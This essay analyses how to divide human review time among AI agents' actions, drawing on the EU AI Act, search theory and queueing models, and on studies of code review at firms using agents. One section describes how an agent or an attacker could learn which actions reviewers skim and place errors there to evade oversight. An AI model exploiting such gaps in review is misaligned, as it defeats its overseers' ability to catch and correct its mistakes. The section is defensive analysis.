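The European Union's AI Act makes a version of the risk rule law. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that maintains a shop's website would probably fall outside both groups, but one that screens job applicants could well fall under Annex III.

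Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market) can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it, or both. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

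The article sets no review time. Its closest provision to a rule on reviewing individual decisions covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately verify such an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Even where it applies, both people could approve within seconds without breaching the article.

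Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not help much, though. Breaks and feedback on performance helped the observers in Mackworth's experiments, but Article 14 mentions neither. A company could meet this requirement with a training course and still give its reviewers more approval requests than anyone could read.

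*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that reviewing an agent's work afterwards cannot be enough where an irreversible outcome would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Its examples of actions that may need a check beforehand include emailing outsiders, moving money and changing live databases. It also cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing. The warning applies to a reviewer who is given five minutes for a check that takes 80.

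No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The whole Act was originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed that timetable, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

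By October, the standards bodies had published only one of those standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament briefing. The Act does not specify how many minutes of review would count as effective oversight, and the standards have not yet done so either.

### Whether a person can find the fault in time

The case for the risk rule starts from expected loss, which is the chance that an action is wrong multiplied by the harm it does if it goes through. If two actions are equally likely to be wrong and equally easy to check, a minute of review prevents more expected loss on the more harmful one. Harm is also easier to judge in advance than τ, since most people can see that deleting a customer database is worse than breaking a photo program. And a pause before an irreversible action gives someone at least a chance to stop it.

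But putting an action in the "approve" tier doesn't mean the reviewer can find its errors. Suppose a team gives every action in this tier 15 minutes of review. One action deletes a database table and has a τ of 2 minutes. Another rewrites the parallel code in a payment system and has a τ of 80 minutes. On the simplest curve, the reviewer catches more than 99% of the errors in the first kind of action and 17% in the second, but the log records both as approved by a person after a 15-minute review. To catch 90%, she would need about five minutes for the deletion and three hours for the rewrite.

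A longer window for the whole tier would help with the rewrite only if the reviewer used the extra time, and it would delay the deletion for no benefit. A short τ also doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will catch a dangerous action. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though the danger was clear.

The lower tiers have a less obvious problem, because "reversible" usually means reversible if somebody notices the error in time. Suppose the agent rewrites a stock-counting program so that several parts run at once, and the new version occasionally drops an item. The team can restore the old code in a minute, so the change goes into the autonomous tier. But the team keeps backups of the stock records for only 30 days. If the fault takes six weeks to surface, no clean backup is left and somebody has to count the warehouse stock by hand. Errors that are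 hard to find tend to last longer, so how hard an action is to check affects how reversible it is.

The agent may also build on the error in the meantime. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes agents that carry an unnoticed mistake from a low-risk action into later, riskier ones. The sales report with the wrong average is harmless until the agent uses it to propose which shop to close. That proposal is in the top tier, but the reviewer sees only the recommendation and a plausible figure.

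Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they watched agents depended not only on risk but also on the complexity of the task, how far they trusted the agent and how rushed they were. Being rushed is a poor guide, though, because it is no reason to expect fewer errors from the agent.

A team that already has tiers can find their weak spots without replacing them. For each type of action in the "approve" tier, it can compare the minutes reviewers spend with a rough estimate of τ. Where the minutes are far below τ, it can add review time, find a better-placed reviewer or stop the agent from doing that kind of work. In the autonomous tier, it should look for types of action with a long τ and ask how long a fault could go unnoticed and still be undone.

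## Dividing review time by both risk and difficulty

Suppose a reviewer has one hour to check the four example actions. She would prioritise the database migration (Action C) under the risk rule and the parallel rewrite (Action D) under the difficulty rule, but neither rule is based on how much more she would achieve by spending another minute on one action than on another.

To make the comparison, the team needs τ and the expected loss, V, for each action. If a migration has a 5% chance of being wrong and a wrong one would cost $40,000, its V is $2,000. The figures below are illustrative. They give τ more precisely than most teams could, since most could only estimate it in bands of 5, 20 and 80 minutes.

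| Action | Chance it is wrong | Cost if it goes through | V | τ | V/τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one setting | 5% | $2,000 | $100 | 2 minutes | $50 a minute |
| B: dependency upgrade | 5% | $8,000 | $400 | 10 minutes | $40 a minute |
| C: database migration | 5% | $40,000 | $2,000 | 20 minutes | $100 a minute |
| D: parallel rewrite | 20% | $2,000 | $400 | 60 minutes | $6.67 a minute |

### What another minute prevents

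On the simplest detection curve, a review of t minutes prevents an average loss of V(1 − exp(−t/τ)). The team wants to choose a time tᵢ for each action i so as to maximise

Σ Vᵢ(1 − exp(−tᵢ/τᵢ)), subject to Σ tᵢ = T,

where Σ means the sum over all the actions and T is the review budget, here 60 minutes. No time can be negative.

After tᵢ minutes on an action, further review prevents loss at a rate of

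(Vᵢ/τᵢ) × exp(−tᵢ/τᵢ)

dollars a minute. The rate starts at V/τ, the last column of the table, and falls as she continues. Suppose it has fallen to $20 a minute for the migration and $12 for the dependency upgrade. Moving one minute from the upgrade to the migration would then prevent about $8 more. Moves like this keep paying until the rate is the same for every action she reviews. Call that common rate λ (the Greek letter lambda). Setting the expression above equal to λ and solving for the time gives

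tᵢ = τᵢ ln(Vᵢ/(λτᵢ)).

If V/τ is no greater than λ, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the action gets no time, because even the first minute spent on it would prevent less than the last minute spent elsewhere. Because every curve has diminishing returns, no other division of the hour does better. If reviewers can recognise only a share c of the errors, the team uses cV in place of V.

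The team still has to find λ, the loss prevented by the last minute of the budget. It can guess a value, add up the resulting times, and raise the guess if they exceed the budget or lower it if they fall short. For the four actions, λ is about $11 a minute. The reviewer spends 3 minutes on the configuration change, 13 on the upgrade, 44 on the migration and none on the parallel rewrite.

The first 14 minutes of the hour all go to the migration, since no other action starts at more than $50 a minute. The configuration change then starts to receive time, followed by the upgrade once the total reaches 19 minutes. The parallel rewrite would receive none until the budget reached 76 minutes.

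### The same problem in search theory

This formula comes from search theory, which is older than software review. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces the field to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues, who worked on anti-submarine warfare for the US Navy during the Second World War. Searchers later used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968.

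Engler's *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (1970) sets out Koopman's simplest case. A target is in one of two areas of sea, with a known probability for each, and the searcher has to divide a limited length of track between them. The chance of detection in each area follows the exponential curve. Engler extends the model to any number of areas and derives a threshold below which an area gets no effort. The mathematics is the same if we replace the probability of each area with the expected loss from each action.

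Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, had already asked the more general question of how to divide limited effort between two related tasks, and Koopman (1957) extended this to searching. Charnes and Cooper (1958), in *The Theory of Search*, reformulated the problem so that a computer could solve it. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, gave a method for detection curves other than the exponential one, which suits many military searches but has drawbacks elsewhere. This matters for code review, where the true curve is uncertain.

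*On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (Hong, 2022) presents the general solution that Lawrence Stone published in 1975. The searcher always puts effort where the return is currently highest, and accepts lower returns as the effort accumulates. This plan is still the best one if the search ends early. A reviewer who might be called away should therefore begin with the migration, even if the configuration change is quicker to finish.

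After finding an error in one action, a reviewer goes on to the next, unlike someone searching the sea, who stops when she finds the target. The expected losses still add up in the same way, even if errors tend to occur together. But when errors are related, finding one can give the reviewer a reason to change the plan partway. If she finds that the agent misread an instruction in the upgrade, and the same instruction governed the migration, the migration's V goes up.

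### Four ways to spend the hour

The next table compares the best division with three simpler ones. The total expected loss is $2,900. Times are rounded, so they may not add up to exactly 60.

| How the team divides 60 minutes | A | B | C | D | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1,550 |
| In proportion to V | 2 | 8 | 41 | 8 | $2,090 |
| In proportion to τ | 1 | 7 | 13 | 39 | $1,390 |
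| By the formula | 3 | 13 | 44 | 0 | $2,150 |

Dividing the time by difficulty alone, in proportion to τ, prevents less loss in this example than dividing it equally. It catches 48% of the errors in every action, regardless of what those errors would cost. The reviewer spends 39 minutes on the parallel rewrite to prevent about $190 of loss, but only 13 minutes on the migration, which has $2,000 at stake.

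In this example, dividing time by risk alone prevents 97% as much harm as the formula, so a team with sensible estimates of V and no estimates of τ would lose only about $60. That result depends on the example, though, and dividing time by risk can prevent less harm than dividing it equally when the most harmful action is very easy to check, like the deletion of a database table described earlier. Suppose the action with a τ of 2 minutes has a V of $2,000, and the others have $400, $400 and $100 in order of difficulty. Dividing time in proportion to V gives 41 minutes to a check that is nearly complete after ten. This prevents about $2,360 of harm, compared with $2,540 for equal time and $2,640 for the formula.

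### Why the hardest action may get less time

Giving all four actions the same V of $725 isolates the effect of difficulty and keeps the total at $2,900. The formula then gives them about 7, 19, 25 and 9 minutes, in order of difficulty, so review time rises with difficulty at first and then falls. This split prevents $1,940 in losses, compared with $1,830 for equal time.

A harder action needs more minutes before the reviewer has caught a given share of its errors, which is a reason to give it more time. But each of those minutes also catches less, so she should move on to other actions sooner. For a given V and λ, the action that gets the most time has a τ of V/(eλ), and it gets exactly τ minutes. In this example, that is about 25 minutes, and an action with a τ above 69 minutes would get no review time.

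The size of the budget determines which effect is stronger. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) works through a search of two equally likely places, one of which takes twice as long to search. This corresponds to reviewing two actions with the same V and with τ of 10 and 20 minutes. With a budget under 7 minutes, the reviewer should spend all of it on the easier action. Beyond that, two-thirds of each additional minute goes to the harder action, in proportion to τ, so the harder action gets less total time until the budget reaches about 28 minutes and more after that. The simplest form of the difficulty rule is therefore close to right for a team with plenty of review time but can be badly wrong for a team with little.

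Research on attention has reached a similar conclusion. In *Optimal allocation of attentional resource to multiple items with unequal relevance*, De Silva and Ma (2018) considered an observer who sees several items and will have to answer a question about one of them. They proved that dividing attention in proportion to each item's chance of being asked about is generally not the best strategy. When attention is scarce, it can be best to ignore some items completely. But if the benefit of attending to an item rises steeply enough at the start, the best strategy gives every item some attention.

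The best way to divide review time also depends on the goal. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) divides a budget for human labels among tasks in which an AI makes predictions and people's answers correct them. Its rule makes the number of labels for a task proportional to the square root of importance times difficulty divided by cost, so a task's share always rises with its difficulty. On a real survey with 68 questions, a version that learned the difficulties as it went needed up to 4.5% fewer labels than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. But the rule is designed to estimate averages accurately, and "difficulty" there means how much people's answers vary after accounting for the AI's prediction. It therefore does not carry over to a reviewer whose goal is to stop a particular bad migration.

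### An action that gets no time

The parallel rewrite gets zero minutes because reviewing it is a poor use of this hour, not because it is safe to approve. If the team lets it through unread, they accept the full $400 of expected loss, and marking it "approved" in the log would wrongly suggest that someone had checked it.

The team can block the rewrite, which avoids the loss but gives up the benefit of the change. It can limit the harm from a fault, for example by running the new code on copies of the photographs. Or it can make the rewrite easier to check. In *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987), a searcher can divide effort between looking for an object and making it easier to detect. For the parallel rewrite, lowering τ from 60 minutes to below about 36 would justify spending some of the hour on it.

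Another option is to add review time. At the end of the hour, another minute would prevent about $11 of loss, so continuing is worthwhile if a qualified reviewer costs the company $2 a minute. Continuing until another minute would prevent only $2 of loss would take just over three hours in total, including 72 minutes on the parallel rewrite. The extra 127 minutes would cost about $250 and prevent about $570 more loss. The parallel rewrite therefore gets no time because review is limited to one hour, and a team whose valuable work repeatedly gets no review time should ask whether it has enough reviewers.

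Giving the rewrite zero minutes also depends on treating all its errors as equally hard to find. Suppose half the expected loss comes from errors with a τ of 5 minutes and half from errors with a τ of 115. The average τ is still 60, but the first few minutes of review now prevent much more of the expected loss, and the best plan gives the rewrite about six minutes. The same arithmetic applies if the team doesn't know whether τ is 5 or 115. A short look is often sensible when it's unclear how hard an action is to check, as long as nobody mistakes it for a full review.

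Expected loss can also understate the stakes when a single error would be ruinous. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 million loss has a V of only $1,000. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends always sending high-impact and irreversible actions to a person. A team can set a minimum review time for these actions and use the formula to divide the remaining time.

### How much wrong estimates matter

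Nobody will know V or τ precisely. To see how much this matters, suppose the team believes the migration's τ is 20 minutes, but it is really 40. The team's plan of 3, 13, 44 and 0 minutes prevents about $1,700 in losses, and the best plan would prevent only about $11 more. If τ is really 10 minutes, the team's plan prevents about $36 less than the best possible $2,380. If the migration's true V is $1,000, half what the team believes, the plan prevents about $14 less than the best one.

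An error of a factor of two in one of these inputs therefore has little effect on the division of time, but it does have a large effect on the forecast. The team expected to prevent $2,150 in losses and would prevent only $1,700.

Larger errors are more expensive, and here underestimating the risk costs more than overestimating it. If the parallel rewrite's V is really $4,000, not the estimated $400, giving it no review time costs about $1,070 out of a possible $3,220. Treating a $400 action as a $4,000 one costs about $600 out of a possible $2,150.

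*Counting the Bandages* derives the same asymmetry for a worker who checks one AI draft at a time with no time limit. Suppose the draft is wrong often enough that she should check it. If she underestimates the chance that it is wrong by a factor of ten, she loses up to 6.7τ minutes, including time lost later to missed errors, compared with 1.4τ if she overestimates it by the same factor. With a τ of 20 minutes, that is 134 minutes against 28.

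The paper tested how a wrong error rate affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs containing nine figures. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told the true rate, it let no errors through. When it was told 3%, it made no checks in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. The experiment used one model with the costs written into its prompt, so it does not show how people would behave, but it does show that a low estimate of V can lead directly to missed errors.

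The error rate used to calculate V must be the agent's rate before review. A common mistake is to estimate it from finished work, after reviewers have corrected some of the errors. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), a theoretical paper, calls this problem "masking". If an agent gets 67% of its actions right and reviewers correct 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is right. A team that uses the remaining 10% as the agent's error rate will underestimate V by a factor of more than three and cut review time on the actions that reviewers have been correcting.

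People may also disagree about V. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three AI personas acting as reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. This is weak evidence of how much human colleagues would differ.

Even a calculated plan is optimal only according to the beliefs behind it. Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, proves that, under mild conditions, some other set of beliefs would have led to a better chance of finding the target. Those better beliefs put more weight on where the target really is, which nobody knows beforehand. For a reviewer, the proof is mainly a reason to update V and τ as results come in.

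### Start-up time and tired reviewers

The formula assumes that a reviewer starts finding errors as soon as she opens an action. In practice, she first has to work out what the agent was trying to do. Suppose this takes five minutes per action. Reviewing the configuration change, upgrade and migration then prevents about $1,940 in losses. Reviewing only the upgrade and migration prevents about $1,980, because five minutes of preparation is too much for a configuration change with only $100 at stake. The configuration change drops out of the plan even though it is the easiest action to check, and the team needs another way to handle it, such as an automatic test.

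Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, studied a related case in which an operator judges a series of identical tasks, such as checking camera feeds. As the operator spends longer on a task, the chance of a correct decision stays low at first, then rises quickly and levels off. They proved that the operator may do best by dropping some tasks and dividing the time equally among the rest. If the chance rises without the slow start, the operator should give every task the same time.

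Start-up time can make it much better to review a few changes thoroughly than many briefly. Suppose ten similar changes each contain one error, with a τ of 10 minutes and a five-minute start-up. In an hour, a reviewer who spends six minutes on each change will catch about one error on average, while one who spends 15 minutes on each of four changes will catch about 2.5. In 1986, Richardson described search problems that account exactly for the cost of switching between places as intractable, but for four actions a short program can try all 15 combinations.

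If a tired reviewer is attentive for only 30 minutes of the hour, the original plan prevents about $1,580 in losses instead of $2,150. Recalculating the plan for 30 attentive minutes would recover only about $20 of the difference, so dividing the time better can't make up for the reviewer's fatigue.

This calculation assumes that her attention fades regardless of what she reviews, so it leaves out the attention that minor requests use up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews and then gets worse with each one. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, and 42% got through when she was sent 64% of all actions. The result follows from the assumed decline, which nobody has fitted to data from real reviewers.

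*Scheduling a Human Channel* (Bastopcu and Ulukus, 2018) includes rest in the scheduling problem. It models an operator who performs worse when overworked or underworked, and sets limits on the share of time spent working. In the best schedule, the operator works without a break until reaching the upper limit, then alternates between work and rest. Tasks of similar difficulty can get different amounts of time depending on where they fall in that schedule. This result is also theoretical, but it supports planning breaks and review times together.

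### An agent that adapts to the plan

So far, we have assumed that the chance of an error in each action doesn't depend on how the team reviews it. That may be wrong if the agent, or someone manipulating it, can learn which actions get little attention. An agent trained on reviewers' approvals could also come to make more of its errors in actions they don't check, without any intention to deceive.

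Search theorists study this as a game between a searcher and a hider. In *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023), the hider chooses one of several boxes, which differ in how long they take to search and how likely a search is to find a hider who is there. The searcher should first open the box with the highest chance of finding the hider per unit of time. A strong strategy for the hider is to choose boxes with probabilities that make them all equally good to open first. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) explains why this strategy favours boxes that take a long time to search and in which the searcher could easily overlook the hider. Applied to the four example actions, this strategy would put the error in the parallel rewrite 65% of the time and in the configuration change only 2%.

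These games measure how long a search takes, whereas the team has a fixed hour, but the detection curve supports a similar warning. Suppose an error would do equal harm in any of the four actions and an adversary knows the plan. The adversary will put the error in the parallel rewrite, where the reviewer spends no time. The team's best defence is to divide time in proportion to τ, which gives the reviewer the same 48% chance of catching the error in any action. This is the rule that uses difficulty alone, which was the worst of the four when errors were accidental.

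The formula is the better starting point for an agent that makes ordinary mistakes. If deliberate sabotage is a serious possibility, a team should check every harmful action, however hard that is.

### A table for everyday use

A team can choose a value of λ, calculate the review times once and round them, so reviewers don't need to work out logarithms for each pull request. The table below uses λ = $10 a minute, which is close to the value in the one-hour example.

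| τ | V = $100 | V = $400 | V = $2,000 | V = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 20 minutes | Do not approve unread | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 80 minutes | Do not approve unread | Do not approve unread | 75 minutes | 200 minutes |

Greater difficulty can raise or lower review time, depending on the column. At $400, raising τ from 5 to 20 minutes adds only five minutes of review, but at 80 minutes the action gets no review. At $10,000, each increase in τ adds a lot of review time. The 200-minute review is too long for one sitting, so the team would have to spread it over several sessions or find a way to shorten it.

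We can test the table on the four example actions, using the bands from the earlier scoring exercise: 5 minutes for the configuration change, 20 for the upgrade and the migration, and 80 for the parallel rewrite. The table gives 3 minutes of review to the configuration change, 15 to the upgrade, 45 to the migration and none to the rewrite. Calculated with the more precise values of τ, this allocation prevents about $2,180, within a few dollars of the best possible result for 63 minutes. The match is partly luck, but it shows coarse bands can be good enough.

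The team then has to make the table fit the time its reviewers have. It can add up the times for a typical week of actions and raise λ if the total is too high. With λ at $20 a minute, an action with a V of $2,000 and a τ of 20 minutes gets about 32 minutes instead of 45. These times cover only the review itself, so the review windows have to be longer.

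## Waiting times, queues and what happens when a window expires

A reviewer might need only 45 minutes to check a database migration (Action C), but the team might wait two days for her answer because she is in meetings or has a dozen other actions to check first. A team that sets only review times hasn't planned for most of that delay.

### What happened to review when firms adopted agents

The most detailed evidence on this delay comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They used records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover code, calendars and Jira, a program in which teams list tasks and mark them as resolved. Because firms adopted coding agents at different times, the economists could compare changes at early adopters with changes over the same months at firms that adopted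 later or not at all.

That comparison is fair if all the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials took, which probably has little to do with how fast a firm was growing. But a firm expecting a busy year could still have sped up its legal approval.

The paper's results changed as its data grew. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, gives the review figures from the August version. Woodruff (2026) summarises the November update in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, and Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a podcast page, gives the same sample for that update.

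| After firms adopt agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

In August, the economists could rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. The November estimate is above that limit, which weakens the claim that agents produce more code but no more software. Five more months of data, newer agents and a different set of firms could all have contributed to the higher estimate. Finished work still grew much less than code did, and review still slowed down.

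### More changes or worse ones

More pull requests would lengthen the queue even if each one were as good as before. Jellyfish reports that those of its engineers who used Bugbot, an AI code reviewer, produced about twice as many pull requests as those who didn't, and reviewers asked them for changes 39% less often. Yet their median cycle time, roughly how long a change takes from start to finish, was 17.8 hours, compared with 5.5 for the others. The company attributes this to more changes competing for the same reviewers. This is one firm's account of its own staff, and the engineers who used the tool may have differed from those who didn't.

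At the firms in the Harvard study, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%, while the average pull request stayed about the same size, according to Pipeline Mag. Volume doesn't explain the increase, but weaker drafts or stricter reviewers would. One engineer told the economists that the company had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages.

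The two causes also compound. If each pull request that a reviewer sends back returns to the queue once, then before agents, 100 pull requests made 113 visits to the queue. Afterwards, there were 123 pull requests, and they made about 154 visits, 36% more.

Pipeline Mag concludes that draft quality is the main problem and that adding reviewers may therefore address the wrong cause. But even if draft quality is the main problem, another reviewer would still add needed hours, because weak drafts take up review time just as additional drafts do. Woodruff reads the same evidence more favourably, as a sign that reviewers are catching bad changes and sending them back. The November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer, which is consistent with Woodruff's reading, though that count can miss serious failures.

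### How far faster coding can go

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar narrowing among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone saved 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

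The economists summarise this pattern with an *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At 1 or above, enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort.

A small calculation shows how low that is. Let X be the amount of code that reaches people and H the human effort they put into it, both starting at 1. If the two count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

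output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. These figures assume equal weights for illustration, but with any weights, an elasticity below 1 limits how much adding code alone can raise output.

Reviewers may not be responsible for all of the shrinkage in gains between writing code and releasing it. Demirer and colleagues fitted the elasticity to that shrinkage and did not observe anyone reviewing. Some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use.

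People in the industry are more likely to blame review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the technology publication LeadDev, in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Since AI tools arrived, reviews had slowed for 38% of respondents and sped up for 25%. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies worry about review capacity. The respondents also disagree with the Harvard data about the size of pull requests, which 67% said had increased.

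### Hours on the calendar and minutes of attention

These studies mostly measure elapsed time too, so a 49% rise doesn't mean that reviewers read for 49% longer. If a change takes 20 hours to approve, including 15 minutes of reading, a 49% rise adds almost ten hours. Doubling the reading time would account for only 15 minutes of that.

One junior engineer in the Harvard interviews worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes. The senior engineer got to the junior's work about once a week.

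The November version divides the delay into two parts. Woodruff reports that changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer and that the active review then took 58.5% longer. The total grew by 56.1%, less than either part, which is impossible if all three averages cover the same pull requests, so the samples or methods must differ. Even the active part can include hours when the author is fixing something or the reviewer has gone home.

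The economists' estimate that firms put 43.4% more labour into review is a better indication of how much attention each pull request received. There were 35.7% more pull requests, so labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. If the estimate tracks hours worked, nearly all the additional delay was time spent waiting.

Companies worried about slow code review long before AI agents. Meta reported in 2022 that improving its reviewer suggestions had raised the number of changes reviewed within 24 hours by 1.5%. It also built Nudgebot, which reminds the people most likely to review a change when it has waited too long. DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges* defines "Time in Review" as the total time a change spends with reviewers across all rounds, and reports that developers became less satisfied as it grew. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and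 Merging* notes that most earlier studies stopped measuring when a reviewer accepted the change, which leaves out any delay after that.

Figures for the time people spend reviewing are rarer. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites a survey in which open-source developers said they spent 6.4 hours a week reviewing code, and a study at Google that found 3.2 hours a week.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 merged pull requests by agents in established projects in May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer.

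### Why a mixture of short and long reviews slows the queue

Many queues for agents' work have only one reviewer. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) quotes a researcher who found that most agent pull requests had a single reviewer, even in the busiest small projects. Larger firms can't always spread the work across more reviewers either. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews.

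For one reviewer who takes actions in order of arrival, queueing theory gives the average waiting time as

W = aE[S²]/(2(1 − ρ)).

Here a is the number of actions that arrive per minute, S is the review time of an action, and E[S²] is the average of the squared review times. ρ (rho) is the share of time the reviewer is busy, which equals a × E[S].

The formula, known as Pollaczek–Khinchine, adds two delays. The first is the time a new action waits for the reviewer to finish her current review, if she is busy, which averages aE[S²]/2 minutes over all actions. S is squared because a long review takes up more of the day, so an action is more likely to arrive during it and then has longer to wait. The second delay is the time she takes to review the actions already in line. There are aW of them on average and each takes an average of E[S] minutes, which adds ρW. So W = aE[S²]/2 + ρW, and solving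 for W gives the formula.

Suppose four actions arrive each hour and the average review takes 12 minutes, so the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. If every review takes exactly 12 minutes, E[S²] is 144 and the average wait is 24 minutes. Now suppose 80% of the reviews take 3 minutes and 20% take 48. The average is still 12 minutes and the reviewer is no busier, but E[S²] is 468 and the average wait is 78 minutes.

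A fixed review time can therefore keep waits shorter, an advantage that the detection curve doesn't show. A team that switches to review times based on risk and difficulty can triple the wait for every action, even if its total review budget stays the same. The delay is most disproportionate for the configuration change, which now waits more than an hour for a 3-minute review.

### Short reviews first, separate lanes and spare time

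The reviewer could always take a short action next if one is waiting. The table compares this with taking actions in order and with adding a second reviewer, so that one handles only short actions and the other only long ones.

| Arrangement | 3-minute actions wait | 48-minute actions wait | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, in order of arrival | 78 minutes | 78 minutes | 78 minutes |
| One reviewer, short actions first | 19 minutes | 93 minutes | 33 minutes |
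| Two reviewers, one for each length | Under 1 minute | 43 minutes | 9 minutes |

Reviewing short actions first more than halves the average wait without extra staff, but long actions wait 15 minutes longer. It also rewards an agent for splitting its work into small pieces, since each piece would go ahead of somebody else's migration. Grouping actions from the same task removes that reward, and a team should group them anyway when it estimates difficulty.

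Review length is also the wrong basis for ordering the queue if delay costs much more for some actions than for others. The team can instead divide each action's delay cost per minute by its review time in minutes and review the action with the highest result first. A migration that is holding up a product launch at $20 a minute and takes 48 minutes to review scores 0.42. A configuration change that costs $1 a minute to delay and takes 3 minutes to review scores 0.33, so the migration should go first.

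With two reviewers, the one who handles the short actions is busy only 16% of the time and can do other work in between. If both reviewers instead took whatever came next, the average wait would fall further, to roughly four minutes, but a configuration change could then get stuck behind two long reviews. A team with only one reviewer can set aside fixed hours for long reviews and do short ones the rest of the day. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that the practitioners it surveyed also named scheduled review time as a way to speed up their work.

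The reviewer's spare time has a large effect on the wait. With the same mixture of 3-minute and 48-minute reviews, one reviewer and no priorities, actions would wait an average of 29 minutes if three arrived an hour and 78 minutes if four did. At four and a half an hour, the average wait would be almost three hours. At five, the reviewer would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing. Sending her fewer actions would therefore shorten the wait for the rest.

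By the same arithmetic, higher volume is a plausible cause of much of the delay in the Harvard study. If reviewers had been spending 30% of their time on reviews, 35.7% more pull requests would lengthen the wait by about 60%, close to the increase the economists found. This is only a rough check, because a firm is not a single queue and these firms also moved people into reviewing.

Real waits are usually longer than the formula suggests. It assumes that actions arrive independently and at random, but an agent that works overnight may leave ten for the morning. It also assumes that the reviewer starts checking each action as soon as she finishes the last, but reviewers also have meetings and other work.

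### When the clock should start

If the clock starts when the agent submits an action, time in the queue counts against the review window, so hard actions would get less time on busy days. The average wait in the mixed queue is 78 minutes, and even a 30-minute wait would leave only 30 minutes of a one-hour window for an action that needs 48 minutes of review.

The clock should start when a qualified reviewer opens the action, so that a migration gets the same review time on a busy day as on a quiet one. A colleague who opens the page out of curiosity, or who finds that she can't judge the change, shouldn't use up the time meant for a qualified reviewer. If she hands the action over, the clock should restart.

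The length of the window then depends on how much of her time the reviewer can spend on reviews. If she can spend half of each hour on them, a 45-minute review needs a 90-minute window.

An action that nobody opens would never expire under this rule, so the team also needs a limit on waiting time, perhaps two hours for short actions and a working day for long ones. If an action passes that limit, the team is short of reviewers and should alert somebody or find another reviewer. The team should never treat the delay as approval.

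Some deadlines don't move when a reviewer opens an action. If a team keeps backups for 30 days, its chance to undo a bad migration ends on day 30, whether or not anyone has looked at it. A check that takes two working days and spans a weekend therefore has to start by about day 26. If the team can't guarantee that, it should hold the migration before it runs.

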